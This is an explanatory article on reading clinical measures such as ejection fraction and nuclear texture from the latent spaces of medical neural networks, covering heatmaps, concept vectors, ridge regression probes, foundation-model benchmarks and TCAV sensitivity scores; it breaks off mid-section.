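# Explaining medical neural networks in clinical measures learned from their latent spaces

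## Why explain a medical network in clinical measures?

A medical neural network is a program that has learned from many examples to predict something about a patient, such as a diagnosis or a disease grade, from a scan, a signal or a health record. It gives the prediction only as a number, so a cardiologist who reads "coronary artery disease, 0.8" cannot tell whether the figure is based on a weakly pumping heart or a quirk of the scanner. Concept-based explanation methods try to relate the prediction to properties that clinicians can name, called concepts. Some concepts are either present or absent, like a bone spur on a knee X-ray. Others have numerical values and are called clinical measures, such as ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat.

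Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) write in *Concept attribution* that networks are difficult to explain to physicians because physicians reason about the size, shape and aspect of an affected region, while a network contains only pixel values, weights and the numbers its layers compute.

### From an image to a point in space

The diagnostic network, the trained network whose prediction someone wants explained, receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. In a convolutional network, a common kind for images, the first layer slides a set of small filters over that grid. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as a bright vertical edge, and produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the pattern occurs at each place. The second layer applies its own filters to those maps and so responds to combinations of edges. Later layers, often dozens of them, repeat this process,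 and the last one produces a probability. Training adjusts the filters until the predictions match the known diagnoses, so the filters need not correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. According to *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024), feature maps from early layers give a viewer some clues, but those from deeper layers are increasingly hard to interpret.

A layer's activation is the set of numbers it produces for one input. If a layer produced only two numbers per patient, we could plot each patient as a point on a graph. With 64 numbers, the graph would need 64 axes and we couldn't draw it, but each patient would still be a point, and we could still measure distances and directions between points. The layer's latent space is the space of all activations it can produce. This space can be enormous for convolutional layers. Graziani and colleagues point out that the feature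 maps, laid end to end, can contain millions of numbers, and they pool each map into a single value before doing anything else.

The later layers compute the prediction from this point. If the network has learned how strongly a heart pumps, the point's coordinates must therefore contain that information. It is more often spread across many coordinates than confined to one, and strongly and weakly pumping hearts then lie towards opposite ends of a direction at an angle to the axes. Most methods in this field assume that such a direction exists.

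### What a heatmap leaves out

Imaging networks are usually explained with heatmaps, which colour the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction and make no use of clinical measures. Such visual explanations still dominate diagnostic radiology, according to a recent review cited in *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs*. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes one of the earliest techniques, class activation mapping. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, multiplies each by its weight for the diagnosis, adds them up and enlarges the coarse result to fit the image. A widely used successor, Grad-CAM, derives the weights from gradients, which measure how much the score for the diagnosis would change if the values in each map rose slightly, so it works on many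 more kinds of network.

Heatmaps are good at showing when a network relies on the wrong part of an image. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes networks for detecting covid-19 on chest X-rays. Some of them relied on the marker that labels an X-ray as taken with a portable machine, which generally means the patient is sicker. A heatmap reveals this as a bright spot outside the lungs.

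Heatmaps highlight regions of an image but give no information on how those regions contribute to a network's prediction, a general limitation listed in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021). *Mask of truth* (Sourget et al., 2024) provides an example from networks that detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. Ophthalmologists judge glaucoma partly by the cup-to-disc ratio, which compares the hollow at the centre of the optic disc with the disc as a whole. The heatmap highlighted the disc, but the paper's other tests left open the possibility that the network responded only to the disc's size and not to the ratio. The same region would light up in either case. Viewers therefore have to infer the reason themselves and will tend to choose a medically sensible one. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer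 Imaging* calls the result an "illusion of interpretability".

People can misread heatmaps even when they only need to know where the network is looking. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Been Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced concept activation vectors. Fifty people recruited online were asked whether a network classified captioned photographs by the object or by the caption. The object and caption were in different parts of the picture, so a heatmap should have been enough. Only 52% answered correctly with heatmaps, about the rate expected from guessing, whereas nearly everyone did with scores for the two concepts. The participants were lay people choosing between two options, so the result is weak evidence about how doctors would do.

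Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, asked doctors to assess heatmaps. Doctors cannot tell a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity as a set of traces, but neural networks can. The team wanted to know whether heatmaps would reveal how. They adapted an existing network using 5,000 ten-second recordings. It classified 74% of the test recordings correctly, and they made Grad-CAM heatmaps for 919 of its correct predictions. Two practising physicians, one in the United Kingdom and one in Denmark, talked through maps in recorded interviews. Without knowing the patients' sex, each also independently assessed 15 maps chosen from the network's most confident predictions on normal recordings. The two then discussed their impressions and agreed on a verdict.

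Neither physician could find a feature of the trace that consistently matched the highlighted areas. Each heartbeat appears on the trace as a sharp spike, and they had expected the same part of every spike to be highlighted, but mostly it was not. Maps for women were almost entirely dark (93%, against 60% for men), so the physicians suspected that the network had learned male patterns and labelled everything else female. They judged the maps not useful and had less confidence in the network after seeing them.

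The study by Storås and colleagues involved two doctors, neither of them a cardiologist, one network and one type of heatmap, so it is weak evidence about heatmaps in general. The task was also unusually hard, since no doctor knows what to look for. An earlier study that applied the same technique to the same question found that the maps concentrated on the downslope of the tallest peak in each beat. Storås and colleagues suspect that their ten-second recordings spread the highlighting across many beats. But even the earlier map doesn't show whether the steepness or the duration of the downslope separates men from women, which an explanation in clinical measures would have to specify.

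### Diagnostic network, concept proposer, interpreter

Researchers add two parts to a diagnostic network to explain its predictions in clinical measures. The first, a concept proposer, is a separate model that maps a patient's point in latent space to concepts or clinical measures. The second, an interpreter, is the method that relates those measures to the prediction.

For example, Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019), in *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*, trained a network to predict whether a person has coronary artery disease from 50 frames of a cardiac MRI scan. The frames cover one heartbeat and are already reduced to outlines of the heart's chambers and muscle. The network compresses each frame into 128 numbers and makes its prediction from the whole sequence. After training it, they took 5,000 people whose scans they had held back and picked the 1,000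 with the lowest ejection fraction and the 1,000 with the highest. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from their activations in a later layer of 64 numbers. This classifier serves as the concept proposer and supplies a direction in latent space along which ejection fraction falls. For the interpreter, they calculated whether a small step in that direction would raise each test patient's disease score, and found that it would for 78% of patients.

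They repeated the exercise with other measures. A step towards a low peak filling rate, meaning the chamber refills slowly between beats, raised the score for 99.6% of patients. The prediction responded more consistently to poor filling than to poor pumping. A heatmap could hardly have separated the two, because both measures describe how the volume of the same chamber changes.

Most papers don't use the terms "concept proposer" and "interpreter". Kim and colleagues call a concept's direction in the latent space a concept activation vector, and Graziani and colleagues, who fit the direction to a measure on a continuous scale, call it a regression concept vector. Other papers call the model that reads the latent space a "probe". Crabbé (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, describes each concept by a region instead of a single direction, because examples of one concept may lie in several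 separate clusters. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) looks for "concept centers" inside language models, using the International Classification of Diseases as its list of concepts. Terms for the interpreter's work include conceptual sensitivity, TCAV score and concept attribution.

All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a finished network without changing it. A concept bottleneck model instead has the concepts built in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)), where g predicts concepts from the image x and f computes the final prediction from those concepts alone. If a radiologist decides that a predicted bone spur is an artefact, she can correct the value and the model recomputes the arthritis grade. The explanation is part of the computation, which no post-hoc method can guarantee. Defenders of the post-hoc route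 reply that it does not reduce accuracy. Graziani and colleagues warn that a built-in constraint may lower performance, whereas their method leaves the network as it is and can be applied to a better one when it appears. Koh and colleagues' results support that worry only in part. On knee X-rays their best bottleneck models graded arthritis slightly more accurately than a standard network (a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level scale), but on bird photographs the best one had an error rate of 19.9% in identifying species, against 17.5% for the standard network. A bottleneck also needs concept annotations for its training images, while Graziani and colleagues manage with about 30 examples. Salahuddin and colleagues add that the concept values in a bottleneck can carry information beyond the concepts they stand for, which weakens the claim that the explanation is complete. Post-hoc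 methods are limited in turn because a concept proposer cannot recover what the diagnostic network never learned. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the knee concepts out of a standard network with linear probes, the typical error was 0.68, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck.

### What clinicians ask for

Researchers often call explanations of this kind user-centric, which here means that they use the terms and quantities of the person who must act on them. In *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design*, Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that transparency is a relationship between an algorithm and a user, so an explanation that suits an engineer may be useless to a surgeon. Their systematic review suggests that developers have mostly relied on their own intuition. Of 68 studies that aimed to make imaging models transparent, none reported research into users' needs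 before building the model, and three evaluated the result with end users.

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians in Toronto. They asked the intensive care staff to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they did not suspect was at risk of one. The clinicians wanted to know which variables led to the prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement, and they wanted those variables to agree with evidence-based practice. They also wanted a measure of certainty. They had little interest in seeing similar past patients when short of time, although this form of explanation is popular among researchers.

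In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 cardiovascular professionals three explanations of the same prediction, a risk of worsening heart failure computed from seven laboratory values. Twelve preferred the bar chart made with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. Participants still asked for normal ranges beside the values and for trends over time. One cardiologist said that for several values a steep rise matters more than any single reading.

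Clinicians may doubt an explanation even when it uses familiar quantities. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) followed 112 clinicians and developers through the design of a tool that predicts a dangerous loss of blood supply after a brain haemorrhage. The developers used SHAP-style values to show how the model worked, but the clinicians wanted to know whether its results made sense for their patient. One physician accepted a high predicted risk when it rested on two established severity grades, but doubted it when the white blood cell count contributed, because the physician knew of no link between that count and the condition. The physician may have been right to doubt it, or the model may have found something new. Bienefeld and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias here, and that risk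 also applies to any explanation limited to measures that clinicians already trust.

The tools in these interviews used inputs that were already in clinical terms, such as vital signs, laboratory values or triage notes. A network that reads scans has no such inputs to list, and the concept proposer is an attempt to supply the clinical terms. None of these clinicians judged a measure read from a latent space, so their support for the approach is indirect. Their stated preferences are also weaker evidence than a trial with clinicians would be.

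Some clinicians care little about explanations. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that demand for explanations is strongest when the machine's result differs from the clinician's, and that some doctors note that nobody asks them to explain their own diagnoses. For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians about brain stimulators that adjust themselves. Nine saw little value in technical details of the algorithm, and only three spontaneously showed interest in formal explanation tools. The clinicians cared most about whether the output was safe, relevant and beneficial to the patient. Yet one described a project in which a hormone level was statistically significant for an algorithm's prediction. The data scientist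 liked the finding, but the clinician recognised the hormone as a stand-in for a drug that only very sick patients receive. The clinician could recognise this because the finding was about a quantity that clinicians know.

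## How is a separate model trained to read a clinical measure from a latent space?

A concept proposer is usually a very simple model, often a weighted sum. To train one, a researcher chooses a clinical measure and obtains its value for a set of images. The researcher then runs those images through the diagnostic network, records the activations of one layer, and fits the proposer to predict the measure from those activations. The researcher checks the proposer on images left out of the fit. The diagnostic network's weights stay frozen throughout.

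### Choosing what to measure

Grading guidelines are a good source of clinical measures because they list what specialists look for. Pathologists grade breast cancer with the Nottingham system, which scores how well the tumour still forms tubes, how abnormal the cell nuclei look and how many cells are dividing. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, expressed the abnormal look of the nuclei as six numbers. Three describe size and shape: the average area of the nuclei, their eccentricity (how elongated they are) and their Euler number (the number of objects minus the number of holes). The other three describe texture inside the nuclei: contrast, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply in brightness; correlation, which is high when one pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's; and angular second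 moment, which is high when the texture is uniform.

Specialists can also directly help choose the measures. Retinopathy of prematurity is abnormal growth of blood vessels in the retinas of babies born early, and it can cause blindness. Enlarged, twisted vessels, known as plus disease, are a sign that it is getting worse, but experts often disagree about where plus disease begins. *Deep Learning Interpretability*, a later book chapter from the same group, describes how ophthalmologists sorted images by severity and sketched the twisting they look for. The researchers computed 143 measures of the vessels and ranked them with 100 random forests, a standard kind of classifier that also shows which inputs are most useful. They then showed the ophthalmologists images sorted by the leading measures. The doctors found curvature informative but could not see the use of one measure of average vessel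 width, though it was among the six measures on the final list.

A researcher can also add a suspected flaw to the list of concepts. For example, if ophthalmologists worry that a network is reacting to watermarks on the images, the researcher can add "presence of a watermark" and hope to find that it doesn't affect the network's output.

### From a yes-or-no concept to a measure

When a concept has no scale or nobody can measure it from the image, researchers can use the concept activation vector from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An analyst collects images that show the concept, such as retinal photographs with microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), and a second set of images chosen at random. In the latent space of one layer, a linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent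 of a plane in more). The concept activation vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the side where the concept is present. In one experiment with everyday photographs, 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine were enough.

Any two sets of images will produce a vector, even if they don't differ in any meaningful way. Kim and colleagues therefore measured the classifier's accuracy on images it was not trained on. They also refitted the vector, typically 500 times, against different random images, and rejected concepts whose results were inconsistent. The accuracies also show where in a network a concept becomes readable. Classifiers could read colours well at every layer, but read objects and people better at deeper layers.

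Forcing a measure into a yes-or-no form wastes information. Clough and colleagues, for example, trained their classifier only on the highest and lowest ejection fractions. It made no use of the 3,000 people in between and cannot convert a patient's point into a percentage. Graziani and colleagues replaced the classifier with a linear regression, which can. If Φ(x) is the activation of the chosen layer for image x, and c(x) is the measured value, they look for a vector v such that

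c(x) = v · Φ(x) + error

The dot means multiplying each number in the activation by the matching weight in v and adding the results. Least squares, the standard way of fitting such an equation, finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors over the concept images. The regression concept vector is v rescaled to length one. It points in the direction in which the measure rises fastest.

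### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer produces only two numbers per patient, z1 and z2, and that we have measured the ejection fraction of some patients by ultrasound. The regression, with a constant term added, gives

ejection fraction = 60 − 8·z1 − 6·z2

A new patient's scan maps to the point (2, 1), so the model's reading is 60 − 16 − 6 = 38%. If ultrasound measures 41% for the same patient, the error is 3 percentage points.

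The weights (−8, −6) form a vector that points towards stronger pumping. Its length is √(64 + 36) = 10, so dividing by 10 gives the unit concept vector (−0.8, −0.6). Moving the patient's point one unit along it, from (2, 1) to (1.2, 0.4), raises the reading from 38% to 60 − 9.6 − 2.4 = 48%. Each such step adds 10 percentage points. A step of the same length at right angles, to (2.6, 0.2), leaves the reading at 38%. Patients with very different scans can therefore have the same ejection fraction, and the network can still distinguish them by the other information it has encoded.

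Researchers mostly use R², the coefficient of determination, to judge the readings on new patients. It compares the squared errors of the readings with the squared errors from predicting the average value for every patient. Suppose the new patients' ejection fractions typically differ from the average by 12 points and the readings are typically off by 6. Then R² = 1 − 36/144 = 0.75. R² is 1 if the readings are perfect, 0 if they are no better than the average, and negative if they are worse, which can happen on new patients.

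### Why so many numbers cause trouble

Real layers are much larger. The first layer of the breast cancer network turns a patch of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 feature maps, each with 112 by 112 values. Kim and colleagues flattened such maps, laying all the values end to end, as did Graziani and colleagues in their first paper. For this layer, that gives about 800,000 numbers per patch, so the regression has to fit 800,000 weights using only 300 patches. With more weights than patches, least squares can usually reproduce every measured value exactly, in infinitely many ways. Most of these solutions depend on chance patterns in the 300 patches and fail on new ones, a problem called overfitting.

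Flattening also leaves the regression without the layout of the image. If a large nucleus moves from the left of a patch to the right, the same filter responds to it, but the response appears at a different place in the list. The regression treats the two places as unrelated, so it has to learn to recognize a large nucleus separately at each.

In 2020, Graziani and colleagues tried two remedies. One, spatial pooling, keeps only the average or the maximum of each feature map, so the first layer yields 64 numbers instead of 800,000. The position of a nucleus no longer matters, which suits a measure such as average nuclear area. But pooling can also discard information the measure needs. For example, a filter that responds to the edges of nuclei may have the same average for many small nuclei as for a few large ones.

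The other remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights:

v = the vector that minimises ‖c(x) − v · Φ(x)‖² + λ‖v‖²

The first term is the sum of squared errors over the concept images, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared weights. λ controls how strongly the formula penalizes large weights. At λ = 0 the formula is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink and the readings move closer together. Many vectors fit 300 patches about equally well, and ridge regression picks one that doesn't depend heavily on any single number. Graziani and colleagues searched for a good λ between 0 and a million.

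### What Graziani and colleagues could read from breast tissue

The network in this experiment had 101 layers and distinguished tumour from non-tumour patches with 92% accuracy, after training on more than 40,000 patches. The 300 patches for the regression came from another collection, in which people had outlined the nuclei by hand. These patches had no tumour or non-tumour labels, but the regression did not need them. The table gives R² for the four measures that worked best, from the first layer (conv1) to a late one (res5a).

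| Measure | Feature maps | conv1 | res2a | res2b | res2c | res3a | res4a | res5a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | flattened | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| | maximum | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | average | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Contrast | flattened | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| | maximum | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
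| | average | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Angular second moment | flattened | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| | maximum | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| | average | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Correlation | flattened | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| | maximum | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
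| | average | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

In the last layer, both kinds of pooling improve R² for all four measures, and taking the maximum works best. Graziani and colleagues conclude that pooling gives more robust vectors for every concept, but their results support this only for deep layers. In early layers pooling often lowers R², which falls from 0.32 to zero for nuclear area at res2a. Adding the ridge penalty to pooled features in the last layer gave an R² of 0.71 for angular second moment and 0.68 for correlation, only slightly above the 0.70 and 0.64 from maximum pooling without the penalty.

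Pooling reduces overfitting without removing it. With 64 weights and 300 patches, a regression can still find patterns by luck. Graziani and colleagues therefore also calculated an adjusted R², which lowers the score according to the number of weights p and the number of patches n:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) · (n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

In the first layer, with maximum pooling, the correction lowered the score for contrast from 0.24 to 0.04, for area from 0.34 to 0.16, for correlation from 0.43 to 0.28, and for angular second moment from 0.49 to 0.35. These corrected values may be too low. The correction is meant for an R² computed on the same images used for the fit, but Graziani and colleagues say they computed theirs on unseen data, where overfitting has already lowered the score. They could not apply the correction to the deeper layers, because those have more numbers per patch than there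 are patches.

Eccentricity and the Euler number are missing from the table because the regression could not predict them reliably. Graziani and colleagues had found in 2018 that R² for the Euler number varied widely between repetitions and averaged close to zero. They suspected that its vector was a random direction. Such a failure is useful because it helps interpreters avoid basing an explanation on a meaningless vector. It doesn't prove that the network ignores the shape of nuclei, because the information could be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot capture.

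The team also tried the method on images of handwritten zeros and ones. The numbers of black and white pixels in an image always add up to the same total, so their vectors should point in opposite directions, and the angle between them was 180 degrees. When the researchers gave the images random values in place of a real measure, R² was zero or negative.

### What they could read from retinal vessels

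The network for retinopathy of prematurity classifies images as normal, pre-plus or plus. Its input is a black-and-white mask of the vessels, drawn by another network, rather than the photograph itself. For the regression, Graziani and colleagues used the roughly 2,000 normal and plus images in the training set. With average pooling, R² was as follows in the first layer, an early block and the last block.

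| Measure | What it describes | First layer | Early block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortuosity, median | length along the vessel divided by the straight-line distance between its ends | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Tortuosity, mean | as above | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Curvature, median | how quickly the vessel changes direction | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Curvature, mean | as above | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
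| Segment diameter, median | vessel pixels divided by vessel length | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Point diameter, mean | width at each point, across the direction of flow | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

These values are higher than those for breast tissue, and adjusting them for the number of weights lowers them by at most 0.03 because there are many more images. They are probably high partly because the regression left out the intermediate pre-plus images, which widens the spread between patients and so tends to raise R². It probably also helped that the researchers calculated every measure from a vessel mask, which is exactly what the network receives. That may be why even the first layer, which has barely processed the image, gives an R² of 0.72 for vessel width. A good fit shows that the information is available at that layer, but not that the diagnosis depends on it.

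Mean point diameter was the easiest measure to read from the latent space, but the ophthalmologists could not see a use for it. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a measure belongs in an explanation for doctors.

The benefit of ridge regression is uncertain. In the early block, it raised R² for mean point diameter from 0.54 to 0.63 with flattened maps and from 0.73 to 0.81 with pooled ones, but Graziani and colleagues elsewhere report 0.80 for what seems to be the same pooled fit without a penalty. Pooling raised R² more than ridge regression did in either case.

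### When a straight direction is not enough

Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar explain why a concept need not follow one straight direction in latent space. Suppose a network that can tell tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart places them at the corners of a square, with tigers opposite zebras. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can name each animal, but no straight line puts the two striped animals on one side and the two plain ones on the other. A concept activation vector for stripes would therefore fail, even though the network places striped and plain animals in separate regions. Weakly pumping hearts could be split in the same way, for example if patients with damage from a heart attack and patients with an inherited muscle disease formed distant clusters.

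Concept activation regions allow for such clusters. The method uses a kernel, a function that gives a high value for two points close together and a low value for two points far apart. For a patient at point h, the concept density is the average kernel value between h and the examples with the concept, minus the average between h and the examples without it. A positive density means the patient lies mostly among examples with the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the boundary with a support vector classifier, which applies the same kernel but keeps only the examples needed to define the boundary. The resulting region can have a curved boundary or consist of several separate areas.

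They compared curved boundaries with the straight-line method on a small network that labels single heartbeats in an electrocardiogram as normal or abnormal. The concepts were four types of abnormal beat that cardiologists had marked. With 200 examples on each side, the curved boundaries were substantially more accurate on new heartbeats, especially in the deeper layers. They attribute this to deeper layers producing fewer numbers, because a flat boundary has more difficulty separating points in fewer dimensions. The advantage was smaller for a network that identifies bird species, where curved boundaries reached 89% and the straight-line method reached 87%.

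Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on data from 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. The inputs included age, a blood test, the stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, which pathologists assign to the most common and second most common growth patterns in the tumour. Doctors combine these scores into a grade from 1 to 5, which was not among the network's inputs. Classifiers fitted to the network's second-to-last layer identified each grade in new patients with 90 to 100% accuracy. A tumour with scores of 3 and 4 is grade 2 if the most common pattern scores 3 and grade 3 if it scores 4, so the layer retained the order of the scores.

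Crabbé and van der Schaar describe this as the network rediscovering the grading system. A more modest reading is that the network preserved a simple function of two of its inputs. The result also doesn't support using curved regions, because they used a linear kernel for this test, which gives a flat boundary.

Curved regions also have practical drawbacks. They have no single direction along which the concept increases, so an interpreter that needs one has to calculate a new direction at each patient's point. They also work with categories, so a researcher would have to divide ejection fraction into bands. A more flexible model isn't always more accurate either. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (Ndubuisi, 2026) predicted patterns of gene activity from images of breast tumours. Ridge regression, a linear method, beat a more elaborate method by 0.097 on the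 same activations and did better in 24 of 27 comparisons. This suggests trying a linear model first and keeping a curved one only if it does better on new patients, although gene activity is not a clinical measure.

### Reading measures from medical foundation models

Attention has since shifted to foundation models, large networks trained on huge collections of medical data that other researchers then adapt to many tasks. Developers now test them with the same procedure, called "linear probing". *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026) treats it as standard practice to freeze the model, average its activations and fit a linear model with a ridge-type penalty, here to predict events such as the onset of sepsis. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Histopathology Foundation Models for Kidney Digital Pathology Images* (2026) does the same for measures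 such as kidney function. It sets the penalty by a formula instead of searching for the best value, and tests the fit by grouped cross-validation. It divides the images into five parts, keeping related images in the same part, then fits the probe on four parts and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been tested. If related images were split between parts, a probe could score well by picking up features specific to a patient whose other images were used to fit it.

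Ejection fraction now has some of the best evidence. In *EchoAlign*, Aly, Taratynova and colleagues (2026) trained a foundation model on 2.87 million heart ultrasound videos and images from 159 clinical centres and compared it with five public ones. They froze all six models and fitted ridge regressions for 25 measurement tasks. The table shows the typical error for ejection fraction (root-mean-square error, in percentage points) on three sets of patients.

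| Test data | EchoAlign | Best of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Private set from 18 centres | 5.02 | 4.77 (EchoPrime) |
| MIMIC-IV-Echo | 7.92 | 6.73 (EchoPrime) |
| EchoNet-Dynamic | 7.40 | 6.49 (EchoJEPA) |

EchoAlign, the newest of the six models, was the best on average at detecting and grading disease, but EchoPrime had the lowest error on 11 of the 25 measurement tasks and EchoAlign on only six. A network that diagnoses well therefore doesn't necessarily encode every clinical measure in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

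A weighted sum on top of a frozen network comes fairly close to the accuracy of a network trained specifically to measure ejection fraction. In *The segmentation ceiling* (2026), the best specifically trained network had a typical error of 5.32 points on EchoNet-Dynamic and an R² of 0.81. If the test recordings were the same, the best frozen model's error of 6.49 points would correspond to an R² of about 0.72, and EchoAlign's 7.40 to about 0.63.

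The error still matters for a single patient. Cardiologists commonly call an ejection fraction of 40% or less reduced. If a proposer with a typical error of 6.5 points estimates 38%, the true value could easily be 44%, in which case an explanation that mentions "reduced ejection fraction" would be wrong. The estimates may also be biased towards the average. A purpose-built network in *The segmentation ceiling* estimated low values slightly too high and high values slightly too low. Ridge regression has the same effect, so an explanation could understate the problem in the weakest hearts.

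Some measures are much harder to read than others. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) used ridge regression to predict more than 1,300 features of cells in microscope images from the activations of three models. The regression predicted brightness and texture best, with median correlations between predicted and true values of 0.28 to 0.68, compared with only 0.02 to 0.34 for shape. These were laboratory cells, not patients' tissue, but the pattern matches the breast cancer study, where texture was readable and two of the three size and shape measures were not. The cause is still unclear, but it may be the models' design, training data or training objective.

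Electrocardiograms have a similar gap. *Reading the Whole Heart* (2026) compared how well several models could predict six standard time intervals. None could predict the duration of the P wave, the small bump that appears when the heart's upper chambers activate (R² was zero or below). The reference values came from automatic annotations, so annotation errors may partly explain this result.

Even when a regression estimates a clinical measure well, it may rely on different evidence than a clinician would. Cardiologists measure the speed of blood through a valve with spectral Doppler, a recording of blood velocity over time. Aly and colleagues had no such recordings in their private test set, so their regressions estimated peak velocity from ordinary moving images and colour maps of blood flow. The regressions may have picked up signs that usually accompany fast flow, such as a thickened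 valve. If so, they would misjudge the velocity in patients who have one without the other.

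## How does an interpreter turn clinical measures into reasons for a prediction?

A concept proposer might estimate an ejection fraction of 38% from a patient's point in latent space, but a cardiologist still wouldn't know whether the weak pumping contributed to the network's prediction of disease. Some interpreters check this by calculating how the original network's output would change if the measure changed. Others fit a much simpler model to reproduce the network's predictions from the measures.

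### Moving one patient's point

Concept sensitivity is the rate at which the network's output rises as a patient's point moves along a concept vector. (It has nothing to do with the sensitivity of a diagnostic test.) For an image x, it is

S(x) = v · ∂f/∂Φ(x)

Here v is the unit concept vector and f is the network's output. Each entry of the gradient ∂f/∂Φ(x) is the rate at which the output changes as one number in the activation increases and the others stay fixed. The dot product of the gradient and v, S, is the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves in the direction v. A higher value of the measure would raise the output if S is positive and lower it if S is negative.

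Take the invented heart network again. The patient's point is (2, 1), the ejection fraction reads 38%, and the unit concept vector is (−0.8, −0.6). Suppose the remaining layers compute

disease score = z1 + 0.5·z2 − 1.5

and convert the score s into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The patient's score is 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73. The gradient of the score is (1, 0.5), so the sensitivity is −0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −1.1. The one-unit step to (1.2, 0.4), which raises the ejection fraction to 48%, lowers the score to −0.1 and the probability to 0.48. The interpreter could report that with an ejection fraction 10 points higher, the network would have put the probability of disease at 48% instead of 73%.

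The score fell by exactly 1.1 because it is a weighted sum of z1 and z2. In a real network the gradient changes from point to point, so the sensitivity is only reliable for small steps. The gradient of the probability in this example also changes. It predicts a fall of 0.22 for the full step, but the actual fall is 0.26.

The clinical change that corresponds to a step of length one also depends on the measure. Here it is 10 percentage points, so the sensitivity is −0.11 per point. For another measure, the same step might be a trivial or impossible change, so comparing the two raw sensitivities would be misleading.

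A step along one concept vector can change other measures too. Koh and colleagues point out that even when a weighted sum predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only this concept changes. In the handwritten digits that Graziani and colleagues used, ones are elongated and have a short outline, while zeros are rounder and have a long one. The vectors for elongation and outline length were 174 degrees apart, so a step towards "more elongated" was almost the same as a step towards "shorter outline". An interpreter can't tell from the sensitivities which of the two properties the network uses. Weak pumping and an enlarged heart chamber often occur together, so they could cause the same difficulty.

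### From one patient to a whole class

A developer who wants to know how a network treats a measure in general has to combine the sensitivities of many patients. The simplest summary is the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), the share of images in a class whose sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = number of images in the class with S(x) > 0 ÷ number of images in the class

The 78% that Clough and colleagues found for low ejection fraction is a share of this kind. Random directions should score about 50% on average, so analysts repeat the calculation with random concepts and accept a clinical concept's score only if it differs significantly from the random scores.

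A TCAV score near 0 indicates an effect as consistent as a score near 1, but in the opposite direction. For the network that separates zeros from ones, the score was 1 for elongation and 0 for both area and outline length. Graziani and colleagues write that TCAV identified only elongation as relevant, but the scores of 0 mean that a larger area or a longer outline would have lowered the output for every image.

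TCAV counts a tiny positive sensitivity the same as a huge one. Graziani and colleagues proposed the bidirectional score in 2018 to take size into account:

Br = R² × (mean sensitivity ÷ standard deviation of the sensitivities)

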